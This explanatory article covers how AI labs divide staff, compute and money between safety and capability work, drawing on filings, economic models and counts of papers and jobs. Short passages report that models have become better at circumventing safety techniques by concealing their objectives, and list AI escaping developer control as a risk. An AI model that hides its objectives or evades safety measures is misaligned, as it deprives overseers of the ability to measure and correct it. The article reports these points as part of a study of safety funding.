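# How AI safety teams compete with capability teams for staff, compute and money

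## What do safety, evaluation and security teams compete for inside an AI organisation?

Companies that build advanced AI employ some people to make their systems more capable, and others to make those systems safe, test them and protect them from theft and misuse. These groups share the same payroll, chips and release schedule, so giving more to one often leaves less for another. The competition matters most at frontier labs, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose models, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. Government agencies and armed forces that build or buy AI face a similar choice between putting a system into service sooner and testing it for longer.

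### The teams and their work

Capability research is work meant to make AI systems able to do more. It includes training stronger models and looking for better ways to train them.

Safety research aims to make AI systems less likely to cause serious harm. It includes alignment, which is work on getting a model to behave as its developers intend, and interpretability, which is the study of a model's internal activity to work out how it arrives at its answers. For example, an interpretability researcher might look for a pattern in that activity that appears when the model gives a false answer despite having information that contradicts it, so that a monitor can flag such answers later. This research can succeed without changing the model's scores on ordinary tests, whereas a capability researcher would count unchanged scores as failure.

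Safety work and capability work overlap. A technique that makes a model follow instructions more reliably makes it both safer and easier to sell. The economist Gan (2026) notes in *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* that outsiders can detect and count chips but have a harder time telling safety research from capability research. Any figure for what a lab spends on safety therefore depends on who classified the work.

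Evaluation means testing a system for dangerous abilities, unsafe behaviour or failure, before and during use. Evaluators produce knowledge about a model, while capability researchers produce a better model. Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential* lists risks including models that find critical software flaws at scale, systems that escape their developers' control, and AI that automates AI research. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, went inside Anthropic to test for the last of these risks. Its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) assesses how far AI was speeding up the company's own research. Anthropic had the right to redact non-public information and removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. METR could still publish its highest-level conclusions and disclose the fact of the redactions.

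Security covers the protection of models, data and infrastructure from theft, sabotage and unauthorised actions. The standard case is stopping a thief from copying a model's weights, the numbers that training produces and that are needed to run the model. Labs now also have to guard against their own software, including AI agents, which are models that carry out tasks by themselves, such as writing and running code. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* reports on the company's ability to oversee, and intervene in, what agents do on its systems. Good security doesn't make a model more capable, and its rules can slow down capability researchers.

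### What the teams need

Headcount, the number of staff working on a function, is the resource outsiders can see most easily. Money pays for those staff, outside testers and compute (computing power, measured in chips, chip-hours or the money that buys them). The research organisation Epoch AI has broken down spending at Anthropic and at two Chinese developers, MiniMax and Z.ai, which published detailed accounts when they went public in January 2026. The Anthropic figures are based on press reports, and Epoch AI calls them "speculative".

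| Spending, $ million | Anthropic, 2025 | MiniMax, first three quarters of 2025 | Z.ai, first half of 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compute for research and development | 4,100 | 142 | 183 |
| Compute for serving customers | 2,700 | 38 | 9 |
| Staff | 2,900 (with other costs) | 48 | 72 |
| Other | (included above) | 86 | 48 |

MiniMax spent about three times as much on research compute as on all its staff, and Z.ai about two and a half times as much. At companies with budgets like these, hiring safety researchers costs less than giving them compute. If a team doubles from 20 people to 40 but keeps the same 1,000 chips, each member has 25 chips instead of 50.

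A larger budget does not immediately buy more compute either. Anthropic typically contracts for capacity 12 to 18 months ahead. Strauss and O'Reilly (2026), in *Anthropic Needs to Disclose Its Tokenomics Before Its IPO*, compare this to an airline leasing aircraft, which starts paying when the planes arrive, whether or not it fills them. Anthropic can also buy compute at short notice, and spent $5 billion doing so in the third quarter of 2026, but at prices well above those of its long-term contracts. So a safety team that wins a larger budget in January cannot count on more chips in February unless managers pay the higher price or another team gives up some of its chips.

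Calendar time is the time safety staff have to study a model before customers get it or a stronger one replaces it. In Gan's model, whether extra compute for safety research also brings extra time depends on where the compute comes from. If a lab reassigns chips used to serve customers, capability research keeps its pace and stronger models arrive on schedule, so safety researchers get more chips but no more time. If the chips come from capability research, stronger models arrive later and safety researchers gain both.

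Teams also compete for authority, especially the authority to delay a release. According to Gan, Anthropic has told investors in a securities filing that it sometimes held a model back, or at first offered it to fewer users, to give its safety measures time to catch up. Someone needs the power to order such a delay and enforce it. Whether a team has that power depends largely on its reporting line, the chain of managers it answers to and who set its budget. An evaluation team could have ample staff and chips, find a serious problem a week before launch, and still be unable to change the date. A small team with a formal veto, meanwhile, may lack the staff to find problems that would justify using it.

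### One pool of chips, three uses

A frontier lab uses its compute to serve customers, to do capability research and to do safety research. Serving customers means running finished models so that they answer questions, write code or do other paid work, which engineers call inference. Gan writes the division as an equation:

$$x + s + i = 1$$

Here *x* is the fraction of compute that goes to capability research, *s* the fraction for safety research and *i* the fraction for customers. The fractions add up to one, so any increase for safety comes from customers or capability research. Gan's calculations assume a scenario with values of 50, 5 and 45 percent, which are not measurements of any lab.

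This equation has no separate term for evaluation or security, although running a model thousands of times to test it and monitoring its agents both use chips. A lab has to decide which of the existing terms to include them in.

The clearest account of how a lab divides its compute comes from Anthropic's *S-1*, the registration statement it filed with the US Securities and Exchange Commission on October 26, 2026, before a planned sale of shares. In the passages that Gan quotes, Anthropic calls its compute "a single, fungible pool", meaning that a chip that answers customers' questions today can run an experiment tomorrow. Research, the development of new models, paying customers and the company's own staff all draw on this pool. Anthropic also states that demand for compute has historically exceeded supply, and that it plans and assesses compute "on a total basis rather than by individual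 workload".

Under this arrangement, managers can quickly give a safety team more chips without buying any, but they can take them back just as quickly, and because demand exceeds supply, another team is always ready to use them. Planning compute as a total also means that nobody has to track how much the safety team received, so a slow loss is easy to miss.

Anthropic's compute is not a uniform pool. The company rents several makes of chip from several suppliers, and Forlini (2026) reports in *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute* that the software it uses to spread work across them took years of investment to build. Gan notes that the company also warns investors it could end up with leased or dedicated equipment that suits its needs poorly. Still, teams can compete for most of the money. Compute was Anthropic's largest operating expense in the second quarter of 2026,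 at $5.6 billion.

Serving customers takes a minority of Anthropic's compute. *Anthropic's IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* (Downing, 2026) reports a compute bill of $8.9 billion for the first half of 2026, less than a third of which went to serving customers. Gan calculates from the same accounts that paying customers received at most 38 percent of compute spending in 2025 and at most 27 percent in the first half of 2026. The remainder is not all research, because it includes free users and the company's internal use of its own models. For OpenAI, Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates a roughly even split between research and serving customers in 2025, with research taking a larger share in 2024.

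### Why the contest is mostly over experiments

The research compute that safety teams compete for appears to be spread across several uses, with only a minority going to final training runs, the runs that produce released models. *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* (Denain and Wu, 2026) compares spending on these runs with total research compute spending at three companies. Final runs took 9.6 percent at OpenAI in 2024 (about $500 million of $5 billion), 22.6 percent at MiniMax and 12.3 percent at Z.ai. The rest went to experiments at various scales, generating synthetic training data, and models that the companies never released.

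MiniMax and Z.ai disclosed their total research compute spending, but Denain and Wu had to estimate the cost of the final runs. They started from the number of arithmetic operations that each model's training took, in FLOP (floating-point operations), and converted it into dollars:

$$\text{cost} = \frac{\text{FLOP}}{\text{peak FLOP per second} \times \text{utilisation} \times 3600} \times \text{price per chip-hour}$$

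Utilisation is the fraction of a chip's theoretical speed that the run achieves. For example, a model that needed 3 × 10²⁴ operations would take about 3.4 million chip-hours on chips with a peak of 9.89 × 10¹⁴ operations per second running at 25 percent utilisation. At $2 per chip-hour, it would cost a little under $7 million. Denain and Wu let utilisation and price vary over plausible ranges. They matched each period's spending with models released a quarter later, because companies spend the money before they release the model.

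The percentages are rough. One video model, Hailuo 02, accounts for about 40 percent of MiniMax's estimated training cost, and it could have cost anywhere from $5 million to $51 million. Without the Hailuo family, MiniMax's figure drops to about 12 percent. The percentages also measure spending, not computation. Experiments tend to leave chips idle more often than final runs do, so final runs probably account for a larger share of computation than of spending. The sample is only three companies and doesn't include Anthropic or Google DeepMind. But the final run would have to be several times larger than estimated to overturn the basic result at OpenAI.

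If the pattern holds elsewhere, a safety team competes mainly with a long queue of other experiments, and seldom with the flagship training run. A manager could postpone any of those experiments by a week, which makes small gains easier for the safety team to win. It probably also makes small losses more frequent, because a manager can postpone a safety experiment without consulting the head of the company. Denain and Wu do not separate safety experiments from the rest, so we can't tell from their figures how often this happens.

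### Share and amount

A compute share is the fraction of an organisation's compute that goes to one use, and it means little unless the reader knows which compute the total includes. If research uses half of an organisation's compute, 10 percent of research compute is 5 percent of the whole. Anthropic estimated that safety work took about 6 percent of its research and development compute, not of all its compute, in one week of July 2026.

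The total amount of compute also grows, so a team can get more compute even as its share falls. If a team goes from 10 percent of 100 units to 5 percent of 400, its compute rises from 10 units to 20, while everyone else's rises from 90 to 380. A company spokesman who says safety compute has doubled and a departing researcher who complains that safety's share has halved can therefore both be right.

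Computing capacity at the frontier has grown faster than in this example. Epoch AI measures capacity in H100-equivalents, the number of Nvidia H100 chips that would provide the same computing power. By its estimates, OpenAI's capacity grew roughly 17-fold, from about 103,000 H100-equivalents at the end of 2023 to about 1.7 million at the end of 2025. A team that had 10 percent of the 2023 total and kept the same amount of computing power would have had about 0.6 percent of the 2025 total.

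The amount of compute a team has determines which experiments it can run, and is the better measure for a study of a fixed, older model. For work that has to keep up with the frontier, the team's share of the organisation's compute is more informative, because larger models take more compute to run and each new one needs fresh testing. Gan assumes in his main model that safety learning depends on the share and not the amount, then checks what happens if that is wrong. The assumption is a reasonable starting point, though nobody has measured the relationship.

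A ring-fenced budget is staff, money or compute that an organisation reserves for one purpose and that managers may not move to another. A compute floor is a ring-fenced budget that reserves a minimum share of compute for a named use, such as safety research.

In September 2026, Anthropic discussed reserving resources for safety work, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Estimated Safety Work Used 6% of AI Research Compute in July* (2026). Even if a lab keeps such a promise, its value depends largely on whether it reserves a fixed amount or a percentage of the total. A lab that sets aside 10 units of a resource when it has 100 is reserving only 2.5 percent by the time it has 400, while a floor of 10 percent would by then be worth 40 units.

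## Why might safety lose resources even when leaders value it?

A lab's leaders can sincerely value safety work and still fund less of it than they would think right on reflection, for at least four reasons. Managers reward the work they can measure, staff under cost pressure gradually use up safety margins, rivals race each other, and much of the harm from an accident would fall on people outside the company. These explanations draw partly on older studies of pay and industrial accidents, so applying them to AI labs takes some extrapolation.

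### A worked example

Suppose a manager has 100 units of compute and gives *c* units to capability research and *s* to safety research, aiming to make this sum as large as possible:

$$v\sqrt{c} + w\sqrt{s}, \qquad c + s = 100$$

The weights *v* and *w* stand for how much the manager values each kind of work. The square roots mean that each extra unit helps less than the one before. At the best division, the last unit adds the same value in either use, so $v/(2\sqrt{c}) = w/(2\sqrt{s})$. Rearranging gives the safety share:

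$$\frac{s}{100} = \frac{(w/v)^2}{1 + (w/v)^2}$$

If safety has half the weight of capability, its share of the budget is 20 percent. If the manager counts only half of safety's value, the ratio *w*/*v* drops from one half to one quarter, and safety's share falls to 5.9 percent, a cut of about 70 percent.

The function is only an illustration. Nobody knows which curve fits a real lab, and the size of the fall depends on the curve. With logarithms in place of square roots, so that returns diminish faster, the same mistake cuts the share from 33 percent to 20 percent. If *c* and *s* are raised to the power of three quarters, so that returns diminish more slowly, the share falls from 5.9 percent to 0.4 percent.

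The mistake would also be hard to notice. Under the full weights, a 5.9 percent share gives a total value only about 2.4 percent below the maximum, because extra capability makes up for most of the lost safety.

### Work that is hard to measure

A manager might count only part of safety's value because the rest is hard to observe. In *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses* (1991), the economists Holmstrom and Milgrom modelled an employer whose worker divides attention among several tasks. The burden on the worker depends on their total effort, so a bonus for one task draws attention away from the others. They illustrate this with the dispute over paying teachers by test scores. Opponents feared that teachers would drill the basic skills tested and neglect curiosity, creative thinking and writing.

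Suppose tests measure basic skills (task 1) imperfectly and nobody can measure higher-order thinking (task 2). If the teacher does some of both, the best bonus rate for test scores is:

$$\alpha_1 = \frac{B_1 - B_2\,C_{12}/C_{22}}{1 + r\sigma^2\left(C_{11} - C_{12}^2/C_{22}\right)}$$

Here *B*₁ and *B*₂ are the value to the employer of a little more effort on each task, *r* is the worker's aversion to risk, and σ² is the error in the tests. The *C* terms describe how quickly effort becomes harder for the worker, and *C*₁₂ is positive when effort on one task makes effort on the other harder. In that case, the more the employer values extra effort on the task nobody can measure (a higher *B*₂), the smaller the bonus for the measurable task should be.

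The best bonus can even be zero. Holmstrom and Milgrom prove this for a building contractor who will do some work without a bonus, and whose work has no value if it lacks some unmeasured quality, such as attention to detail.

Strictly, the theory describes how a well-informed employer avoids the problem. Safety loses when the employer ties pay, promotion or praise to whatever is easy to count. At a frontier lab, revenue, test scores and release dates are easy to count, whereas a safety researcher's greatest success might be preventing an accident, which is hard to count. Safety may also be getting harder to measure. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction*, reports that Anthropic told investors its models had become better at circumventing some safety techniques, including by concealing their objectives. The company warned that its ability to measure how well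 its models are aligned "may decline as a result".

Holmstrom and Milgrom suggest splitting the work so that one employee does the tasks that are hardest to measure and another does the rest, with strong bonuses only for the second. Creating a separate safety team does roughly this. But someone still has to divide the budget between the teams, and an executive judged on revenue has the same reason to favour work that raises revenue. This point about executives goes beyond Holmstrom and Milgrom's model, which covers workers' attention rather than departmental budgets.

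Holmstrom and Milgrom's other remedy is to restrict the competing activity. An employer that can't reward a task directly can make neglecting it less attractive, and they explain many bureaucratic rules this way. A guaranteed minimum of compute for safety teams or a compulsory testing period would work the same way.

### Drift under cost and workload pressure

Safety can also lose resources when nobody has a bonus at stake and nobody decides to cut it. In *Risk management in a dynamic society*, Rasmussen (1997) drew on decades of research into industrial risk to describe an organisation as moving within three boundaries: economic failure, unacceptable workload, and the point beyond which work is no longer safe. Managers move it away from economic failure by asking for lower costs, and staff move it away from overwork by finding easier ways to do things. People also vary how they work from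 day to day, which Rasmussen compared to the random motion of molecules in a gas, and the pressures from managers and staff turn that variation into a drift toward the safety boundary.

Backup defences make this harder to see. A hazardous plant usually has several, so skipping one has no immediate effect. Whether that is safe depends on what other people have done to the remaining defences, and they may not have mentioned it. Rasmussen applied this to the ferry that capsized at Zeebrugge. Ship designers, port planners, cargo and passenger managers, schedulers and the crew had each made choices that suited their own part of the business. Together, these choices impaired the ship's stability and led to an unsafe docking procedure.

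An evaluation team might shorten its tests from ten days to eight because it expects monitoring to catch whatever the tests miss. Meanwhile, the monitoring team checks fewer alerts because it assumes the evaluators tested the model for ten days. Both cuts look reasonable, and nothing goes wrong for months.

Rasmussen thought safety campaigns could counter this drift, but only while they lasted. He also doubted that wider safety margins would help much, because people adapt to a margin by using it up. He preferred to show staff where the boundary of safe operation lies and let them practise working near it. A frontier lab would find this advice hard to follow, because nobody knows exactly where that boundary is for a new model.

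His evidence comes largely from investigations of disasters, including Bhopal and Chernobyl. These cases show that drift can precede an accident, but not how often organisations under similar pressure avoid drifting, because investigators rarely study those organisations.

### Racing against rivals

Even a lab that resists all internal pressure still has competitors. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013; published in *AI & Society* in 2016) presents a simple model of this, in which *n* teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability drawn at random between 0 and μ, and chooses a safety level *s* between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). The team with the highest capability minus safety wins, and its AI then works as intended with probability *s* or causes a disaster with probability 1 − *s*. Enmity, *e*, measures how much a team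 minds a rival's success, from 0 (it doesn't care who wins) to 1 (a rival's success is as bad as a disaster).

Suppose no team knows anyone's capability, and one of them lowers its safety by a tiny amount ε. Its chance of winning rises by ε/μ, and winning is worth *se* more than letting a rival win. But it would have won anyway with probability 1/*n*, and in that case it has added ε to the risk of disaster. The gain and the loss balance when

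$$s = \frac{\mu}{en}$$

or at complete safety if this comes to more than 1. With μ and *e* both equal to 1, two teams each choose a safety level of one half, so the chance of disaster is 50 percent. With five teams it is 80 percent. Halving the enmity removes the risk entirely for two teams and lowers it to 60 percent for five.

In this example, the chance of disaster rises from 50 to 67 percent if the two teams can see each other's capabilities, because the leading team cuts its precautions to stay ahead when its rival is close.

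*The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) models firms racing to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning systems that match or exceed people at a wide range of cognitive tasks. Each firm divides scarce resources between speed and safety. In the model, when more firms share a fixed pool of resources, more of the pool goes to speed. Once the market passes a critical size, firms keep racing even though they expect AGI to do them more harm than good. UChicago Harris (2026), the policy school where two of the three economists work, quotes Dziuda as explaining that a catastrophe would hurt a firm whether or not it had taken part, so the firm may as well try to win.

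In this model, giving each firm more money always brings AGI sooner, but it doesn't always make AGI more dangerous. When there are few competitors, firms with more resources can also spend more on safety.

There is little evidence about how people behave in such races. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) had pairs of volunteers choose repeatedly between safe and unsafe development. A safe choice moved a player forward one step. An unsafe choice moved the player one and a half steps and paid more, but raised the player's own risk of a setback after winning or tying. The maximum risk was 10, 60 or 90 percent, depending on the group.

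The results did not support the hypotheses that Fernández Domingos and Han had registered in advance. Volunteers chose unsafe development about as often at 90 percent as at 60 percent, and their general attitude to risk didn't predict their choices. In a later, exploratory analysis of 338 participants, the odds of an unsafe choice were 1.8 to 1.9 times as high when the opponent had just made one. The effect of falling behind was less certain, reaching statistical significance in only one of the two fullest models. The experiment therefore gives modest support to the idea that people copy a rival's risk-taking. However, the volunteers were not running labs, and each risked only a private setback, whereas a real AI disaster could hurt both rivals.

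That difference could make rivals more cautious. Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, model two firms that continually choose how fast to develop, knowing that a disaster would permanently end profits for both. When the firms are level, both pause if they are only slightly beyond what current safety knowledge can handle, but race if they are further beyond it. Grace (2023) argues that AI development may not be a simple arms race. One developer's safety work can benefit everyone, and each extra developer who speeds up adds to the danger, so going slowly may be the best choice even for a selfish developer. A firm may also be able to slow its rivals by making a credible commitment to caution, as happens in the model of Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues.

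### Harm that falls on outsiders

The race would distort budgets even if each company paid for all the damage it caused, but in practice companies wouldn't pay for all of it. If a company worth $200 billion has a 1 percent chance of an accident that does $2 trillion of damage, the expected damage is $20 billion. The owners can lose only what the company is worth, so their expected loss is at most $2 billion. A $5 billion safety project that removed the risk would be well worth the money for society, but the owners would lose by funding it. If the manager in the worked example counted only a tenth of safety's value for this reason, the safety share would fall from 20 percent to about a quarter of 1 percent.

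No lab could collect the full value of reducing AI risk from the people it protects, and for the most serious risks, the value it leaves uncounted could be enormous. In *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, Jones (2025) uses the value people place on avoiding smaller risks of death to infer that avoiding a 1 percent risk is worth about $100,000 per person, more than a year's economic output per head. In most of the scenarios he considers, this justifies spending at least 1 percent of national income a year on reducing AI risk, even without counting future generations.

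Company law is part of the answer. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) says that Anthropic, as a public benefit corporation, must balance stockholders' financial interests, the interests of people materially affected by its conduct, and its stated public purpose. A trust whose trustees are meant to have no financial stake generally elects a majority of the board. But the duty to balance these interests doesn't determine how much weight each one gets. Chakravorti (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO filing spends 69,800 words on AI's risks to investors*, complains that the filing includes little about the risks to people other than investors.

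### Forces that push the other way

Some safety work also makes a model easier to sell, so even a manager who cares only about sales will fund part of it. In the worked example, a manager who overlooks half of safety's value would again give safety a 20 percent share if the product benefits were worth as much as the overlooked half. But the money would probably favour work that customers notice over work such as detecting whether a model is hiding its objectives, which may never win a sale.

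Labs also have a reason to spend on safety because some skilled researchers choose an employer by its attitude to safety. The State of AI, a website, describes a *Wall Street Journal* interview with Coxon, who joined Anthropic in 2026 because of its reputation for safety. He told the newspaper that the safety work there was sincere but hard to protect when competitors were moving. This is one person's account, but it suggests that a reputation for safety can attract staff without guaranteeing them resources.

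Liability makes a company pay for some of the harm it causes others, but only until the company runs out of money. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) argues that compulsory insurance could extend this effect for frontier AI companies, because insurers would demand minimum precautions before selling a policy. However, Anthropic points out in its filing that the whole insurance industry may lack the capacity to cover a catastrophic AI incident. Insurance therefore looks better suited to moderate accidents than to the largest ones.

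Regulation can slow a company and its rivals at the same time, which no company can do alone. According to UChicago Harris, this helps explain why some AI leaders ask for stricter rules while investing billions in development. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, the commentator Mowshowitz (2026) interprets Anthropic's filing to mean that the company will slow its development only if the whole industry does. Fudenberg and Koh cite critics who warn that such rules could mainly protect established firms and their profits. Rules may also draw money away from open-ended research and toward whatever they require, such as a particular test.

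A serious failure can lead a company to give safety more resources. It can bring lawsuits and lost customers, and it shows managers that they were closer to the boundary of safe operation than they had assumed. If Rasmussen was right about safety campaigns, though, the extra resources will last only as long as someone keeps up the pressure. The incidents of 2026 give some chance to check this.

### When a low share is efficient

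A low safety share doesn't prove that any of this has gone wrong. Spending on poor projects doesn't improve safety, and Jones's estimate of how much society should spend depends on how effective the spending is. Suppose 20 safety researchers can each make good use of 50 chips, or 1,000 in total. A lab that gave them 10 percent of a 100,000-chip research cluster would leave 9,000 chips idle. Extra safety compute also helps less if safety knowledge improves without it, as it can in Gan's model of compute allocation.

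The worked example shows why outsiders find it hard to tell neglect from an efficient choice. A manager who overlooks half of safety's value gives safety a 5.9 percent share, and so does one who counts all of its value but correctly judges that the available safety projects are half as productive.

Earlier neglect can cause a shortage of staff or projects, since a lab that never funded safety research will have trained few people to do it. AI may also be easing the staff shortage. Anthropic told investors, in a passage that Nolan quotes, that its models increasingly perform its research, "including our safety research". The company added that misaligned models could undermine that work, so human experts remain necessary. A shortage of staff or projects is a better reason to avoid a sudden, large increase in the safety budget than to keep safety's share low for years while qualified people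 are asking for more chips.

### What each explanation predicts

Several explanations can fit the same cut, so its timing and the kind of work it affects are more informative than its size. Most of the theories did not originally cover lab budgets, so the predictions below extend them.

| Explanation | What should happen | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| Work that is hard to measure | Open-ended safety research loses resources before testing that produces scores or meets a legal requirement | Open-ended research keeps its share while managers tie rewards more closely to revenue and test scores |
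| Drift under pressure | Testing time and staffing shrink in small steps that nobody announces, and gains made after an incident fade | Testing time holds steady through several rushed releases |
| Racing against rivals | Cuts follow competitors' launches, and common rules or believable commitments reduce them | Cuts are just as common where an organisation has no close rival |
| Harm that falls on outsiders | Security against theft of a company's own models does better than work on public catastrophes, which gains when liability grows | Companies fund work on public catastrophes equally well without legal or commercial pressure |
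| Few good projects or qualified staff | Safety teams leave chips unused and posts unfilled, and extra money achieves little | Safety teams have staff and promising experiments waiting but can't get chips |

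## How much do AI labs spend on safety?

The most direct public figure is Anthropic's estimate that safety work used about 6 percent of its research and development compute in one week of July 2026. No comparable figure for OpenAI or Google DeepMind appears to be public. Outsiders have instead counted publications, staff and job adverts, but each of these counts can rise while safety's share of resources falls.

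### What the labs disclose

Company accounts sort spending by what the company bought, so they reveal little about its purpose. *Anthropic files to go public on NASDAQ as $ANT* (Franzen, 2026) reports that Anthropic spent $3.15 billion on personnel and $3.17 billion on sales, marketing and partnerships in the first half of 2026, on top of its compute bill. The cost of safety research is spread over personnel and compute because it uses both. Epoch AI's spending breakdown has no category for safety either.

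Anthropic also has reasons to present its safety spending differently to different audiences. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic’s S-1 shows $16.3 billion in revenue*, reports that the company warned investors that staff, many of whom joined for the safety mission, could leave if they feel it isn't living up to that mission. This gives Anthropic a reason to look generous in its safety spending. But investors may not want to hear that safety is expensive, and Mowshowitz thinks Anthropic used the S-1 filing to play down its willingness to accept real costs for safety.

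Labs publish a system card with most new models, and some also publish risk reports. These documents describe what the lab tested, which safeguards it uses and how dangerous it thinks the model is. They are good evidence that somebody did the work, but even a 200-page system card doesn't show how many people it took.

The broadest comparison of companies is the *AI Safety Index* (2026) from the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works on large-scale risks from technology. According to Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026), seven outside reviewers graded nine companies on 37 indicators, relying mostly on public documents. The institute also sent out a survey, which Alibaba, xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral did not answer. Companies scored lowest on existential safety (preparation for risks to humanity's survival), where none got more than a D+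 and six got an F.

Those grades reflect the reviewers' judgement of quality, so they can't be used to estimate budgets. A company could spend heavily on research the reviewers consider inadequate and get an F, or raise its grade by publishing a policy that cost almost nothing to write.

### Counting publications

*How Much of AI Labs' Research Is Safety?* (Finke, 2026) covers 59 posts from OpenAI's blog, 86 from Anthropic's and 233 papers from Google DeepMind's publications index, up to the end of 2025. An AI model estimated from each title the probability that the item was about safety, capabilities or something else. Finke counted an item as safety if its probability of being about safety rounded up to one, then fitted a curve to each company's safety share over time.

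The share rose at OpenAI, rose slightly at Google DeepMind and fell at Anthropic. The last result surprised Finke, because Anthropic has the strongest reputation for safety of the three. The 90 percent confidence intervals overlapped or nearly did, so the study doesn't establish a ranking.

Anthropic's decline in Finke's study may not be real. A commenter pointed out that many of the company's safety posts appear only on a separate alignment website, which Finke's program did not search. Finke agreed that a second version should include them. If Anthropic moved more of its safety writing to that site over the years, that alone could have produced the downward trend. Finke suggested another explanation, that the company's product side had become more vocal. The study also gives every item the same weight, whether it took one person a week or ten people a year.

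Another commenter objected that frontier labs rarely publish research that would help improve the best models but publish safety work more freely, which makes safety look like a larger part of their research than it is. Finke had expected labs to publish successful capability results after about six months, but the commenter replied that most are never published.

A little algebra shows how much this could matter. Let *s* be the true fraction of a lab's projects that are about safety, and suppose the lab is *k* times as likely to publish a safety project as any other. Safety's fraction of the published work is then

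$$q = \frac{ks}{ks + 1 - s}$$

At a lab where 10 percent of projects are about safety, *q* is 18 percent if *k* is 2, and 40 percent if *k* is 6. So a lab that becomes more secretive about capability research will seem to be turning toward safety, even if nobody changes projects. This might explain some of the rise at OpenAI. The estimate for Google DeepMind is biased in the other direction, as the same commenter noted, because the lab publishes a lot of scientific work that has little to do with its main language models. Those papers make safety a smaller share of its output than of its frontier research alone.

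In the wider field, safety's share of papers accepted at ICLR, ICML and NeurIPS, three of the largest machine-learning conferences, rose from 0.3 percent in 2019 to 8.3 percent in 2026. Over the whole period it was 4.2 percent, or 2,328 of nearly 56,000 papers. An AI model classified the papers by title and abstract, and the 2026 figure does not yet include NeurIPS.

But the conference figures mostly reflect research at universities and other institutions. Authors from OpenAI, Anthropic or Google DeepMind appeared on at most a tenth of the safety papers. The figures also leave out work that labs publish only on their own websites, where much of Anthropic's safety research appears. A lab's safety team could therefore lose half its chips without visibly changing the 8.3 percent figure.

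### Counting people

In *Anthropic, OpenAI Talk Safety. Headcounts Don’t*, the columnist Olson (2026) made a rough estimate of staffing at the large AI companies and concluded that the people working on safety "might fit on a single transatlantic flight". If that means about 300 people, they would make up less than 6 percent of the 5,300 employees that Nolan reports for Anthropic at the end of September 2026, even if they all worked there, and Olson's estimate covers more than one company. The estimate depends on who counts as safety staff. Including security engineers, or the staff who deal with abusive customers, could make it several times larger.

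Job adverts are easier to count than spending. *What do frontier AI companies' job postings reveal about their plans?* (Denain and Hutcheson, 2026) examines the labs' open positions in early March 2026. Research made up 12 percent of openings at Anthropic and 7 percent at OpenAI. Sales and related work made up 31 percent at Anthropic, up from 17 percent a year earlier, and 28 percent at OpenAI, up from 18 percent.

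Denain and Hutcheson did not count safety separately, but their figures suggest that there were few safety research jobs. They found 21 openings in OpenAI's chip development effort and put these at 3 percent of the total, which implies about 700 openings at the company. Research jobs of every kind made up 7 percent, or around 50. Unless OpenAI was listing many safety researchers under other headings, it was advertising for a few dozen at most.

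Safety's share of job openings looks very different under another set of categories. The website *What frontier AI labs are actually building*, which names no author, collected job descriptions from 25 AI companies in May 2026. It lists 195 openings in sales at OpenAI, 29 percent of the company's total, and 58 in "trust and safety", about 9 percent. That is a larger share than all of research had in March. However, "trust and safety" usually means protecting users and stopping people from abusing a product, so someone in such a job might work on payment fraud and never on alignment.

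The two counts also differ on hardware. The website's count includes 60 hardware and silicon openings at OpenAI, nearly three times the 21 chip jobs in the March count. OpenAI may have increased its hiring in between, but the broader category could also include work on consumer devices and robots, which Denain and Hutcheson counted separately. A count of safety jobs could vary just as much depending on which jobs the category includes.

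Even a perfect count of job adverts would not measure how many staff a team has. Denain and Hutcheson warn that one advert can lead to ten hires or none, and that a team with 20 openings might be large and growing or might not exist yet. If half of a safety team resigns and the lab advertises for replacements, safety's share of openings rises while its share of staff falls.

The adverts could still help show whether safety teams are short of qualified people. Epoch AI's *Leading AI companies* includes a daily archive of openings at OpenAI and Anthropic, so a researcher could track how long individual safety posts stay open. If most of them stayed open much longer than comparable capability posts, that would support the idea of a shortage. If they closed quickly, a shortage of applicants would be a poor explanation for a small team. Some adverts disappear because the lab cancelled the job,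 though, so the researcher would also need to check who was hired.

### Counting compute

Anthropic's accounts are roughly consistent with research and development using 60 to 70 percent of its compute. If so, the 6 percent of research and development compute that went to safety was 3.6 to 4.2 percent of the company's total compute.

Epoch AI puts Anthropic's bill for compute and infrastructure at almost $10 billion for July to September 2026. If the week in July was typical, safety work accounted for roughly $360 million to $420 million of that, or about $1.5 billion at an annual rate. The three-month figure is close to Anthropic's entire compute bill for 2023, which was $433 million. It is also about 25% of the company's average quarterly spending on sales, marketing and partnerships in the first half of the year, which was almost $1.6 billion.

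These sums depend heavily on that one week. Teams use research compute unevenly, because they may run a large experiment for ten days and then spend a month analysing it. A week in which the lab was testing a new model before release would give very different figures from a week in the middle of a big training run. Anthropic also made the estimate itself. The estimate is much better evidence than a count of blog posts, but one observation can't show whether safety's share is rising or falling.

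Headcount misses much of what a lab spends on safety because it leaves out compute. Anthropic's personnel costs in the first half of 2026 work out to an annual rate of about $1.2 million per employee, based on the September headcount. At that rate, 300 safety staff would cost about $360 million a year, roughly a quarter of the estimate for safety compute.

The main public evidence about OpenAI's safety compute concerns its former Superalignment team, which by some accounts received far less than the 20 percent of compute it was promised.

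### What counts as safety work

Measures of safety spending based on publications, headcount or compute all depend on which work counts as safety, and some of the largest items are the hardest to classify.

Training a model to follow instructions is hard to classify as either safety or capability work. A newly trained language model continues whatever text it is given, and further training teaches it to answer questions, do as the user asks and refuse some requests. Researchers developed much of this further training to align models, and a model that ignores instructions is less safe, but nobody could sell a chatbot without it. If a lab counts all of it as safety spending, it can report a high share while doing only what a company indifferent to safety would also do.

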